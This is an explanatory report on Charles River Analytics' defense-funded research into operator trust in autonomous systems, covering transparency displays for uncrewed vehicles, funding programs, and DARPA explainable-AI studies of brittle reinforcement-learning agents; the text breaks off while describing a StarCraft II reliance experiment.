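# Charles River Analytics' research on human-machine teaming and trust in autonomous systems

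## The company, its military sponsors and the meaning of calibrated trust

Charles River Analytics is a research contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that develops AI software, robotics and operator displays, mainly for the US military. Much of its work concerns human-machine teaming, in which people share a task with machines that can act partly on their own. Trust is a recurring problem in such teams. An operator who trusts a machine too little wastes it, and one who trusts it too much will sooner or later hand it a job it cannot do. (The firm is separate from the consultancy Charles River Associates, also known as CRA, and from Charles River Laboratories, which serves drug developers.)

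Greg Zacharias, an aerospace engineer with a doctorate from MIT, co-founded the firm in 1983 and was its vice president, then its president until 2015. He left to become Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, serving from May 2015 to January 2018. From July 2018 to 2021 he was chief scientist to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. He also sat for more than ten years on the National Research Council's Committee on Human Factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment.

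Inknowvation's *Charles River Analytics Inc*, a company profile last edited in 2021, lists specialties beyond trust, including robotic platforms, computer vision and a tool called BNet, which condenses causes and effects into a network of probabilities. Charles River Analytics' *Autonomy and Robotics* describes the firm's current use of causal models to produce simple explanations of how deep learning systems work. The firm's customers include the Defense Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the intelligence agencies.

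Charles River Analytics became employee-owned in 2012 and says it "joined forces with GRVTY" as it entered 2026. Arlington Capital Partners (2025), a private investment firm near Washington, announced in March 2025 that it had formed GRVTY to sell defense and intelligence technology to the government. The exact date and terms of the deal between Charles River and GRVTY do not appear to be public. The terms could affect the research, because much of Charles River's money has come from programs reserved for small businesses, and a subsidiary of a larger group may not count as one.

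### Who pays, and for what

The firm's defense contracts from 2000 to 2020 totaled about $443 million, according to Government Contracts Won, a website that aggregates contract records. The site is unofficial, so the figure gives only a sense of scale.

Some of the money comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. DARPA typically sets a goal for a research program and contracts several competing teams to pursue it. It also provides small-business funding, through which Charles River Analytics received roughly $1.5 million for a toolkit to help experts solve problems together.

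That route consists of two programs, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), a federal agency that spends $100 million or more a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of that spending for SBIR. Agencies that spend $1 billion or more must set aside another 0.45% for STTR, in which the small business works with a university or other nonprofit research institution. The Navy has been a steady customer. According to a Navy SBIR profile, the firm won its first award in 1993 and more than a hundred after that.

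Awards come in phases. In Phase I, a firm studies whether an idea is feasible. In Phase II, it builds a prototype or makes a comparable advance. Phase III is commercialization, which the agency must fund from other budgets or leave to private buyers. *Small Business Research Programs* (2024), a Government Accountability Office audit, gives totals for 2011 to 2020 that work out to about $200,000 per Phase I award and $1.26 million per Phase II award, in 2022 dollars. That is enough to build and demonstrate something, but any controlled experiment with trained military operators has to be funded from the same money.

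The sponsor usually picks the problem, too. GAO found that from 2019 to 2021, the Navy made all of its awards, and the Army 98%, on topics where the agency had defined a specific need and firms proposed solutions. The Air Force made 34% of its awards this way, which left firms far more room to propose the need themselves. Officials told GAO that the Defense Department uses the programs mainly to procure technology for its missions. A contractor that delivers a working display has therefore done what the customer asked, even if no one has measured how the display affects operators' trust.

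The rules for staying in the programs also give a firm little reason to publish. A business with 16 or more Phase II awards over ten years must show sales, outside investment or patents, or it may not submit new Phase I proposals for a year. Stricter standards for the most experienced firms, in force since 2023, exclude patents. Published experiments don't count toward either standard. GAO did not study publication, so the link between these rules and a shortage of papers is an inference, though a fairly natural one. The 2026 law that revived both programs after a six-month lapse, and extended them to September 2031, also gives firms a reason to focus on products rather than papers, because it allows awards of up to $30 million to move Phase II prototypes into use if the firm finds matching funds.

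The evidence does not show that frequent winners do poor research. GAO found that 3.4% of Phase II awards to the 22 firms with the most awards led to a patent, compared with 5.1% for firms with 16 to 49 awards, but it did not name the 22. Many firms protect their inventions by other means, and patents are a poor measure of whether an operator makes better decisions. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) found that experienced firms were more likely than others to achieve certain innovation outcomes, though it grouped firms differently from GAO.

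The funding system produces many announcements. ASDNews' *The Future of Human-Machine Teams* (2019) carried one about MANTA, a kit that fits onto robotic vehicles so that one user can "easily direct" them. The announcement is good evidence that the Army paid for the work and of what the firm set out to build, but it would take a trial with soldiers to show whether they find the vehicles easy to direct.

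The shortage extends beyond one contractor. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that few US military research programs on autonomy or AI studied trust in human-machine teams directly. Most tried to "build trust into the system" with features such as transparency and reliability. Konaev and colleagues considered such features necessary but not sufficient, since people also differ in how they respond to them.

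### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Human-factors researchers commonly define *trust* as a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Konaev and colleagues define it more narrowly as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do defined tasks. The broader definition suits military work better because it includes risk.

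*Reliance* is whether the person hands a task to the machine or keeps it. *Trustworthiness* is how well the machine actually performs in a given situation, and this can vary a great deal from one situation to the next. Konaev and colleagues cite the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the system recognized pedestrians accurately in simulations but coped badly with people who behaved unexpectedly, for instance by jaywalking or walking alongside a bicycle. A safety driver could not have known when to take over from a single figure for the system's accuracy.

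A person's trust in a machine is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with the machine's trustworthiness, so that the person relies on the machine when they should and not otherwise.

In a hypothetical example, a robot has to deliver 100 loads, 60 over dry ground and 40 over wet. On its own, it succeeds 95% of the time on dry ground and 50% on wet. The operator can instead steer it by remote control, and then 80% of loads arrive on either surface.

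A calibrated operator lets the robot drive on dry ground and steers on wet. The expected number of deliveries is 60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.80 = 89. Now take an operator who has only ever watched the robot on dry ground and trusts it just as much on wet. They hand over every trip, and 60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.50 = 77 loads arrive. The overtrust costs 12 loads, all of them on wet ground. The opposite mistake is to see a few wet-ground failures and give up on the robot everywhere:

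| Operator's trust | Trips the operator steers | Expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated: high on dry ground, low on wet | 40 | 89 |
| High on both | 0 | 77 |
| Low on both | 100 | 80 |

The distrustful operator loses 9 loads and also spends 60 trips' worth of attention on ground where the robot drives better than they do.

Over all 100 trips, the robot's success rate is 77%. An operator who believes this rate applies to both surfaces will steer every trip, because they succeed 80% of the time by steering. They end up with 80 deliveries, the same as the operator who distrusts the robot outright. Their estimate is right on average, but they cannot tell the good conditions from the bad, and raising or lowering their trust on both surfaces alike would not fix that.

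Calibrated trust alone also does not determine when an operator should rely on a robot. Let *p* be the robot's chance of success, *h* the chance when the operator steers, and *t* the number of loads lost elsewhere because the operator spends time steering one trip. Letting the robot drive itself is the better choice when *p* > *h* − *t*. If the operator has nothing else to do, *t* is about zero and the robot must beat the operator's own 80% success rate. If the operator is also minding three other robots, and steering one trip means losing 0.4 of a load elsewhere, the robot only has to beat 40%. It then makes sense to send the robot across wet ground with a 50% chance of success, even though the operator rightly does not trust it very much.

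This complicates the measurement of trust. Konaev and colleagues list three common methods: questionnaires, physiological signals such as brain activity, and behavior, such as whether a person takes the system's advice. A researcher who looks only at behavior would record the busy operator as overtrusting. A questionnaire alone would show a person's attitude but not what that person will do with a real load to deliver.

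The kind of autonomy the firm is selling makes this problem worse. Its *Autonomy and Robotics* describes a move from "human-in-the-loop" operation, where a person takes part in each decision, to "on-the-loop" control, where the machine proceeds while a person watches and can step in. This is a form of *supervisory control*, in which a person directs and monitors machines that carry out the task themselves. A supervisor makes fewer decisions about whether to rely on the machine, but each one covers more of the mission and leaves less time to notice a change in conditions, such as the ground becoming wet.

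### Modeling the operator, measuring the machine, informing the operator

Researchers can work on the gap between trust and trustworthiness in three different ways, and success in one does not imply success in the others.

They can model the operator's trust. In the delivery example, such a model would infer from the operator's answers or choices that the operator expects the robot to do as well on wet ground as on dry. In *‘TRUST’M’ models human-machine trust to establish, maintain, and repair trust*, Aptima, another defense contractor, describes a system it developed with Carnegie Mellon University that models a person's trust in a machine teammate, assesses the machine's actual competence, and changes the machine's behavior to make the two match. Its test task came from the work of intelligence analysts. Both estimates need to be sound, because a system that misjudges the operator's trust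 will correct an error the operator never made.

They can measure the machine's trustworthiness by finding the 95% and the 50%, ideally before the robot sets off. This requires no human subjects, only enough trials in enough conditions and a way to handle untested conditions. Charles River's ALPACA project, on robots that estimate their own competence, is an example of this approach.

Another approach is to show the operator what the machine can do. Most of the firm's work on trust seems to take this approach, including the display projects TITAN and EXTRA and the CAMEL project on explaining learned agents. Charles River Analytics developed TITAN for the Air Force to study displays for crews who team with uncrewed vehicles. Charles River Analytics' *Developing a testbed for evaluating human-AI collaboration to enable safer, smarter interactions* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory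 has also funded a platform on which scientists can compare interface designs. A display can be no more accurate than the estimate behind it, and one that wrongly reports 95% on wet ground will lead a careful operator to the wrong choice. Even a correct figure doesn't help if the operator misreads it or has no time to look. Only an experiment with people can show whether reliance improved both in conditions where the machine does well and in conditions where it does badly.

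The firm's publicity tends to blur the difference between building trust and calibrating it. It describes one robot interface, PAL, as a product that "builds trust", and its causal explanations as "helping humans develop trust in autonomy". More trust would be welcome on dry ground, but if the robot is less reliable on wet ground, a good explanation should lead the operator to trust it less there.

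The table shows the main programs related to trust. The Navy project is an STTR Phase II award that Charles River Analytics lists among its 2024 news.

| Program | Sponsor and date | Aim | Kind of public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANTA | Army, 2019 | Let one user direct one or more robotic vehicles | Press release |
| TITAN | Air Force, STTR Phase II, 2022 contract | Design displays for teaming with uncrewed vehicles | Company article |
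| Mission planning | Navy, STTR Phase II, $2 million, 2024 | Bring human-AI teaming into mission planning | Contract announcement |
| Interface testbed | Air Force Research Laboratory, $1.7 million follow-on | Evaluate interface designs for human-AI teams | Contract announcement |
| CAMEL | DARPA | Explain a learned agent so that people know when to use it | Research papers |
| ALPACA | DARPA | Have robots estimate and report their own competence | Research papers |

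## Displays for supervising uncrewed vehicles and AI planners

An operator who supervises six different vehicles through planning software has to work out why the software sent a particular vehicle to a particular target, whereas an operator steering a single drone by stick knows where it is going. *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems* (Kilgore and Voshell, 2014) sets out the approach to this problem that Charles River Analytics developed with Navy funding.

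Kilgore and Voshell write about *transparency*, the degree to which a display lets an operator see a machine's state, plans, reasons and limits. Control stations often hold the relevant facts, but the operator typically has to click through each vehicle's specifications to find them. For example, an aircraft may need extra distance from other traffic because it cannot detect and avoid it, or an underwater vehicle may lose contact during a long mission. Kilgore and Voshell warn that operators who cannot follow what the automation is doing tend either to switch it off or to leave everything to it.

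### Drawing the limits of the work

Their method, *ecological interface design*, was used early on in nuclear power stations and petrochemical plants. The name comes from a theory that animals directly see what their surroundings allow them to do. For example, a person can see without measuring that a gap is wide enough to walk through. A fuel reserve or a radio delay has no natural appearance, so the designer has to create a visual form for it.

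Before sketching a screen, designers build an *abstraction hierarchy*, a map of the system that runs from its physical parts up to its purposes, with links showing what each part is for and what each goal depends on. Keeping a sensor over a search area, for instance, depends on how long the aircraft can stay there, which depends on fuel. Fuel use depends on engine speed, altitude, wind and distance. Designers use the map to identify which quantities an operator needs to see together. They then assign each quantity a visible property, such as line thickness or icon size, so that the operator can see a limit instead of calculating it. Finally, they build prototypes and revise them with experts and potential users.

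One of the strategies that Kilgore and Voshell draw from this work is to make the facts behind an automated decision visible at a glance. An ordinary map shows clearly why a route bends around a threat, but it does not show speed or sensor quality. When the planner passes over a nearby vehicle and sends a distant one, it looks like a mistake. In their redesign, a vehicle's icon gets larger as its time to the target gets shorter, and more opaque the better its sensor suits the task. Here is how three hypothetical vehicles would look:

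| Vehicle | Distance and speed | Time to target | Sensor for this task | Icon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 km at 60 km/h | 10 minutes | Poor | Medium, faint |
| B | 40 km at 480 km/h | 5 minutes | Good | Large, solid |
| C | 30 km at 90 km/h | 20 minutes | Good | Small, solid |

The new icons make B stand out, whereas A looks like the obvious choice on an ordinary map. The icons also let the operator see why the planner chose B without opening three windows and remembering their contents.

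This display works best when one vehicle is best on both factors. If B were unavailable, the operator would have to compare a medium, faint icon with a small, solid one, and the display would not help them decide whether a better sensor is worth ten more minutes. The icons also show only the factors that the designer picked. If the planner rejected B because it was low on fuel, B would still be the largest and most solid icon on the map, so the planner's sound decision would look like an error to the operator.

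The fuel display uses a second strategy, which is to show each number in context. A row of squares represents the full tank, with shading for the fuel each leg of the mission will use and a red line for the minimum reserve. Suppose a vehicle has 16 squares of fuel, its planned legs will use 11, and it must keep 3 in reserve. A new task that uses 4 squares would leave only 1, so the display turns the shortfall of 2 squares red. Operators often do this arithmetic in their heads while replanning. With the display, they can try flying the first leg higher or the third leg slower and see whether that saves enough fuel. A companion timeline shows whether the new task would make a vehicle miss the time window for its original job or delay another vehicle working with it.

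The remaining strategy is to direct the operator's attention. When an aircraft is about to fly out of range of its emergency landing site, the operator must confirm another one. The display marks the point where the aircraft will go out of range with a thin stroke across the flight path. As the aircraft approaches, the mark grows, and the display adds details and a recommended site. Kilgore and Voshell also learned that operators often need to remember tasks timed relative to an event, such as checking the fuel five minutes before reaching the search area. Some wrote the clock time on a Post-it note, but that time became wrong if a headwind delayed the flight. The new display lets them attach the reminder to the event.

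Kilgore and Voshell were still working on a formal evaluation when the paper appeared. In its proposal for the Navy project behind the paper, reproduced in Navy SBIR's *Advanced Mission Display and Planning Tools (AMPT)* (2012), Charles River Analytics expected to reduce operators' workload, staffing or training needs. The firm now lists lower workload among AMPT's benefits and cites "feedback from representative users", but gives no measurements. It does not appear to have published a test of its displays with operators. Designers can use feedback to find confusing screens, but they can't rely on it to judge whether a display improves decisions, because people can like a display and still make worse decisions with it.

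### The Army's transparency model and experiment

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), an Army Research Laboratory report, reproduced the figure of the icon design before Kilgore and Voshell's paper was in print. The report proposed a general model of what a transparent display should contain. Slides from SINTEF (2018), a Norwegian research institute, also present Kilgore and Voshell's strategies as design guidelines.

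*Situation awareness* means noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model applies a similar division to the information that a machine gives its operator:

| Level | What the display shows | Example with vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | B is heading for the target |
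| 2 | Reasoning and the constraints behind it | B is the fastest vehicle with a suitable sensor |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, chances of success and uncertainty | B should arrive in about five minutes, or later if the wind rises |

Chen and colleagues used the icons and the fuel display as examples of level 2. They did not think every display needs all three levels, since an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. They also did not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display may show that a machine is unreliable.

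They also reviewed earlier experiments, which they read as consistent evidence that ecological displays help people understand and predict automated agents. In a study of displays more generally, Neyedli and colleagues found that people relied on automation more appropriately when the interface showed how reliable it was. In an air traffic control task, however, Bass and colleagues found that graphics of uncertainty were useful but that adding projected flight paths did not significantly improve accuracy.

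The Army then tested the three levels itself. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) analyzed data from 45 college students, in three groups of 15, who watched a simulated ground robot travel with a squad of soldiers. Over six scenarios, the students answered questions about what the robot was doing and why. The first group saw only colored icons showing the current status of the robot's battery, mechanical condition, communications and perception. The second also saw zones where shelling, terrain or radio conditions would help or hinder the robot. The third saw all of this plus the robot's projected status and the uncertainty about each zone.

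The students filled in an 11-item trust questionnaire before and after. Average trust rose only in the second group:

| Display | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Status and zones | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Status, zones, projections and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 |

The change over time differed across the groups (p = 0.045), but follow-up comparisons found no significant difference between any two groups. A different before-and-after questionnaire on trust in robots showed no such effect (p = 0.677).

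The results for situation awareness were weaker still. On four questions that every group could answer, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% correct. An overall test was significant (p = 0.014), but none of the follow-up comparisons was. Boyce and colleagues also used a wider set of questions, including some about hazards, to compare the two groups that had more information, and found no difference. Reported workload did not differ significantly either.

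When asked which parts of the display they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 students in the third group named the current status icons. None named the projections or the uncertainty markings, the features that distinguished their display from the others. In the second group, 11 named the zones. Boyce and colleagues suggest that people given a lot of information relied on the most basic parts of it. They say the experiment's size makes it better suited to a pilot study.

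Even a much larger version of the experiment would not have answered the main question, which was whether the second group's extra trust was well placed. The students only watched the robot and could not take over from it, so the experiment had no measure of reliance. It also did not test whether trust fell when the robot became less reliable. Chen and Boyce worked on both Army reports, but for the experiment their team predicted that more transparency would raise trust, which readers of the earlier report had been told not to expect.

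### Losing contact with a teammate

When a vehicle drops out of radio contact, a typical display marks the place and time and changes the vehicle's status from "active" to "lost". Depending on its type and instructions, the vehicle may then continue on its course, hold its heading and altitude indefinitely, or head for an emergency landing site after a short wait. An operator who misremembers which of these it will do will look for the vehicle in the wrong place.

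Kilgore and Voshell designed a display for when an uncrewed vehicle loses contact. It draws the path the vehicle should be following, estimates how far along it the vehicle is, and shows where the vehicle would turn if contact returned. Suppose a drone loses contact at 10:00, with orders to continue for five minutes and then fly to a landing site at 200 km/h. At 10:11, the display would place it 20 km along that last leg. The display only calculates this position, so the drone's icon would keep moving toward the landing site even if the drone had crashed at 10:01.

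TITAN (Tactical Interfaces for Teaming with Autonomy) addresses the problem for Air Force pilots who work with uncrewed aircraft. According to Charles River Analytics' *TITAN*, the cockpit display shows the pilot when communications with an uncrewed teammate resynchronize and presents information about communications and the task plan in context. The firm does not appear to have published what the pilot sees while contact is down, so the 2014 design is the best available guide to its thinking on this.

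In the first phase, the firm worked with Michael Rayo of Ohio State University and a flight-test company to write detailed missions and identify what a pilot would need to know in each. They added complications, including overwhelming amounts of data, readings that did not match real conditions, and ambiguous messages. Nicolette McGeorge, who leads the project, says a pilot may have to wait for more information or guess because time is short.

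The firm has a flight simulator for testing TITAN displays, and the second phase is supposed to support more demanding tests. A useful test would cut contact with the aircraft at a known moment, have it leave its expected path in some trials but not others, and record how soon pilots stopped trusting the display.

### Talking to ground robots

Charles River Analytics' *FOLLOW-ME* describes a ground-robot interface for soldiers on foot, who have less time to study a screen. It lets them use speech and gestures instead of a remote control. The robot can follow its leader, carry equipment and avoid obstacles. A soldier can tell it to "come closer" or "drive two meters to your 6 o'clock", and can point to clarify an order, for example to show which vehicle they mean. The robot gives verbal and non-verbal feedback. The firm first developed the technology for the Army under the name MINOTAUR.

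MANTA, the add-on kit for robotic vehicles, extends this to larger jobs and several machines. Vehicles with the kit can share information, and the prototype for ground vehicles can also work with small drones. When it announced the Army's funding, Charles River Analytics gave "monitor the back of the red building for activity" as an example of a spoken command. This command leaves the robot to choose a route and a viewpoint and to decide what counts as activity, so the soldier needs to find out how the robot interpreted it before relying on the robot. A robot that named the building and its intended position, instead of just replying "understood", would give the soldier a chance to correct it.

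### Planning with AI

In JUPITER, a Navy project on mission planning, the firm moved from directing vehicles to deciding which parts of a planner's job to give to AI. Charles River Analytics' *JUPITER* reports that the team first identified where AI would most affect planning and built simple simulations to test ways of dividing the work. The second phase added more types of mission and methods for evaluating people and AI as a team. The firm is now trying to move the results into Navy programs but has published few technical details.

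A display for a conventional planner can show the constraints that engineers wrote down. A *deep reinforcement learning agent*, a neural network trained by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, contains no such list, which makes designing a display for it harder. Charles River Analytics' *EXTRA* sets out a plan to train agents in simulations resembling Navy and Marine Corps operations, add reasoning about terrain and the mission, and build tools that translate the agents' decisions into explanations. The firm used small scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II for demonstrations.

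Charles River Analytics says the Navy awarded $3 million for the work. Jeff Druce, who co-leads it, told the Navy League's magazine Seapower (*Charles River Analytics*) that the deliverables of the 24-month contract were "mostly demonstrations and software based". He also wanted to pit AIs against one another to see how they perform. Such a contest would test how well an agent plays, but not whether an officer who reads its explanations can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

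The firm's $9.9 million DARPA contract for trusted AI in operations planning is for the second phase of SCEPTER, the Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency. Charles River Analytics is to deliver MERLINS-STAFF, a system that combines machine learning with domain knowledge. It is meant to generate strategies that rival those of human experts and to help military staff compare more plans, examine their weaknesses and plan further ahead. Michael Harradon, the project's leader, says the $4 million first phase cut training time by a factor of 1,000, handled games lasting more than a day and produced plans that people could understand.

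According to DARPA's *SCEPTER*, the program can explore scenarios with up to 10,000 simulated agents at 10,000 to 100,000 times real-time speed. Even at the lower speed, one computer could simulate about 400 days of fighting in an hour. Because no staff could read that many plans, DARPA wants software to score them and pass a few of the best to more detailed simulators and human reviewers.

That saves the reviewers time, but it also makes their job harder in one way: the more plans a search compares, the more likely it is that the top plan scored well because of a mistake in the simulator. A clear account of the plan's steps would be just as convincing if the simulator were wrong, so reviewers need to know which assumptions the plan depends on and how well it does when those assumptions change.

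## Explaining a learned agent so that people know when to use it

To explain what a deep reinforcement learning agent does, people first have to find out what its actions depend on. Charles River Analytics worked on this from 2017 to 2021 in the CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning) project with Brown University, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Roth Cognitive Engineering. Charles River Analytics' *CAMEL* values the four-year DARPA contract at close to $8 million.

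DARPA's Explainable AI program funded the work. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) describe eleven teams building explainable systems, a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluating the results. DARPA wanted users to "appropriately trust" AI, in other words, to have calibrated trust in it, and made this one of its measures of success.

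In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesize that a good explanation improves the user's *mental model*, their working idea of how the machine behaves and when it fails. The better mental model should then lead to appropriate reliance and better results. An early CAMEL study, *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019), suggests that the first step can fail. It tested explanations of a pedestrian detector with 22 people. The explanations raised trust and acceptance, but they did not help people predict what the detector would do.

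### An agent that had memorized its game

The CAMEL team began its work on learned agents with Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of lines, scores the first time it covers each segment, and dies if it touches one of five enemies. The trained agent usually finished all or most of the first level. It sometimes ran toward an enemy and turned away at the last moment, which looked like clever tactics.

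Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) wanted their software to produce explanations such as "the agent went west to avoid an enemy, and would have kept going straight if the enemy had not been there". In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, they report that it could not produce anything sensible. After much debugging, they began to suspect the agent rather than their software. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere, and the agent's score fell sharply every time.

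Removing a single enemy made the agent play significantly worse on average, and removing more made it play even worse, even though fewer enemies should make the game safer. Amidar's enemies move along fixed tracks at a constant speed, so their positions work like a clock. The agent had apparently learned to use them as a signal for its next move.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem at CAMEL's two partner universities. They built a version of Amidar in which they could change one feature at a time. When they filled in one line segment before the game started, which left the agent slightly less to do, its reward fell by an order of magnitude. On boards with filled segments, the agent often stood still until the game ended.

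The results on boards with filled segments are clearer evidence of memorization than the results on boards with missing enemies. Witty and colleagues trained an agent on boards with filled segments, and it earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward, so the changed game was quite learnable. An agent trained on boards with missing enemies earned only 14%, which suggests that those boards are hard for this kind of agent to learn.

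There is nothing to explain about a memorized policy, because an explanation that mentions an enemy is true only if the agent responds to enemies consistently. Druce and colleagues compare the agent to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and cannot say what he would have done in a different scene.

Other training methods can produce agents with more to explain. The team trained agents on 10,000 variants of CoinRun, a game designed to offer many different levels. An agent of the type used for Amidar then handled 80% of new variants, and one trained with a different algorithm handled 90%. Witty and colleagues also found that starting each Amidar training game with 50 random moves nearly doubled the agent's reward on altered boards.

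### Two measures of whether to trust the agent

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) describes an interface that showed users whether one of the brittle Amidar agents was in a situation it could handle, instead of explaining its individual moves. The interface plotted two measures over the course of a game.

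*Value estimate error* compares the future reward that the agent's network predicts with the reward the agent actually goes on to earn:

VEE = Σ |*Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ)|

*Q* is the predicted reward for taking action *a*ₜ in game state *s*ₜ, and *V* is the actual reward from that point on. Both discount later rewards. The sum runs from the current step to the end of the game.

Nobody can compute this live, because *V* includes rewards the agent has not yet earned. The team had to run each game to its end first. Druce and colleagues suggest using the error accumulated so far instead, but then a user would get the warning only after the agent had started to go wrong.

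The sum also depends on how long the game lasts. An agent that is off by 1 point at each of 200 remaining steps has a total error of 200, while one that is off by 5 points per step but dies after 10 steps has a total error of 50 and so looks more trustworthy. Witty and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the error at a single state. They also kept the error's sign, which showed that the agent always overestimated how well it would do in unfamiliar states.

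*Distance to the nearest training sample* measures how unfamiliar the current state is to the network:

DNTS = min ‖*F*(*s*′) − *F*(*s*)‖²

*F*(*s*) is the set of values in the network's penultimate layer when it processes the current state *s*. The minimum is over all the stored training states *s*′. The team used this layer because comparing raw pixels reveals little about which differences matter in the game. Unlike value estimate error, this distance can be calculated without knowing the future.

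The two measures are more informative together than separately:

| Value estimate error | Distance from training | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The agent predicts well on familiar ground, but may have memorized it |
| Low | High | The agent has generalized to a new situation |
| High | High | The situation is new, and the agent misjudges it |
| High | Low | The network treats the situation as familiar but misjudges it |

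The last combination would be the most dangerous in live use, because the only measure available at the time would give no warning. Witty and colleagues found that Amidar agents did worst in states far from those seen in training, where the large distance would serve as a warning. They pointed out that another network might instead fail by confusing states that differ in important ways.

A low error does not guarantee good play, either. An agent that correctly predicts it will earn nothing has an error of zero.

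The interface also had a "What If" panel, which was easier to interpret. It showed how well the agent would perform if someone added a line segment, filled one in or moved the player. A green border meant the agent would earn more than 75% of its usual average and a red border meant less, so users could see which changes the agent could tolerate.

### The Amidar study

Druce and colleagues tested the interface with 18 people, some of whom saw the game without explanations. Participants watched three agents in 12 video sequences and rated them on five-point scales. They then looked at 36 still images from games and predicted how well each agent would do.

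| Average rating | With explanations | Without | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.32 | 2.6 | t(10) = 1.71, p = .058 |
| Acceptance | 4.02 | 2.67 | t(10) = 2.72, p = .03 |

Druce and colleagues report a statistically significant increase in both trust and acceptance in the abstract, but in the body of the paper they say the difference in trust was not significant (p = .058). That p-value seems to come from a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about .12.

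The number of participants is also unclear. A standard t-test on two groups has two fewer degrees of freedom than participants, so 18 people would give 16. The paper reports 10, which implies only 12 people. A version of the test for groups with unequal variances can give a lower number, but getting 10 on both questionnaires would be quite a coincidence. Druce and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

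The explanation group also had about 15 minutes of training, compared with less than five for the others, and could have rated the system higher partly because of the extra attention. The trust questionnaire mixed several judgments: whether the agent performs well, whether its actions are easy to follow, whether the participant could judge when to trust it, and whether they trusted the interface. Someone who had learned exactly how brittle the agent was should agree that they can judge when to trust it but disagree that it performs well. An average over all the questions cannot distinguish this person from someone who is mildly positive about everything.

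The prediction task was a better test of calibration, and the explanations made little difference there. Druce and colleagues concede that users may not have formed a significantly better mental model. If people trust a brittle agent more but can't predict its failures any better, their trust is no better calibrated, and they may rely on the agent in more of the situations where it fails. Charles River Analytics' *Explainable AI* still cites user studies "demonstrating increased trust" to support the firm's approach.

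### Causal models and counterfactual explanations

CAMEL's main idea was to explain a network with a *causal model*, a model of which factors influence an outcome and what would follow if one of them changed. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, argued that someone who asks for an explanation wants to know what change to the input would change the output. They defined the effect of a feature on an outcome as

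Effect = P(outcome | do(feature), evidence) − P(outcome | evidence)

The "do" means that the researcher sets the feature instead of just observing it. Suppose a network's estimate of the chance that a photograph contains a pedestrian falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when someone removes the person's head from the image. The effect of removing the head is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. Comparing photographs with and without visible heads would be less informative, because photographs without heads often lack other body parts too.

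The user also has to understand the features. A model that traces a decision to one neuron might be correct but would be useless to a soldier. Harradon and colleagues therefore trained additional networks to condense the neurons' activity into a few features that a person might recognize.

For the strategy game StarCraft II, the team chose readable features directly. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, an entry in the DARPA program's public toolkit, describes a model that predicts the agent's action from features such as "number of enemies in the top half of the screen". The model learned from several hundred episodes of play and was over 99% accurate on data held back for testing. To explain an action, the software searches for changes in the features that would lead to a different action. This produces a *counterfactual explanation*, for example that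 the agent would have moved to another location if there had been more than two enemies in the top half.

The counterfactuals could be wrong despite the 99% figure. Suppose the strongest enemies always arrive from the top of the map, and the agent responds to their position. A model that uses only enemy strength could predict every action in the test data, but it would be wrong about a strong enemy arriving from the bottom. To check, researchers would have to create that situation in the game and run the agent.

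Even with a correct model, someone has to choose which counterfactual to show. A large change in one feature might alter the agent's action, and so might small changes in several. Druce and colleagues cite a philosophical example in which flowers die because nobody watered them. The gardener could have saved them, and so could the Queen of England, but only the gardener seems relevant. They tried to rank counterfactuals by plausibility and concluded that automating this kind of judgment remains an open research question. A player may also want counterfactuals about things they control. "The agent would have held its ground if you had moved your marines closer" suggests something to do next time, whereas a statement about an enemy's health only helps the player recognize the situation.

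### Playing StarCraft II with an unreliable partner

The final CAMEL study used a small custom StarCraft II game. The player uses two groups of five marines to defend a base against three enemies with different amounts of health, and can command both groups or hand one to the AI. Each surviving marine earns 20 points, and the base's supply depot earns up to 100 depending on its remaining health, so a perfect wave is worth 300.

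The researchers made the AI fail in about a third of the waves. In one version, it failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. The AI's marines then stopped attacking and walked toward the enemy. Players could therefore do better by using the AI selectively. Unlike the Amidar study, this study measured reliance directly.

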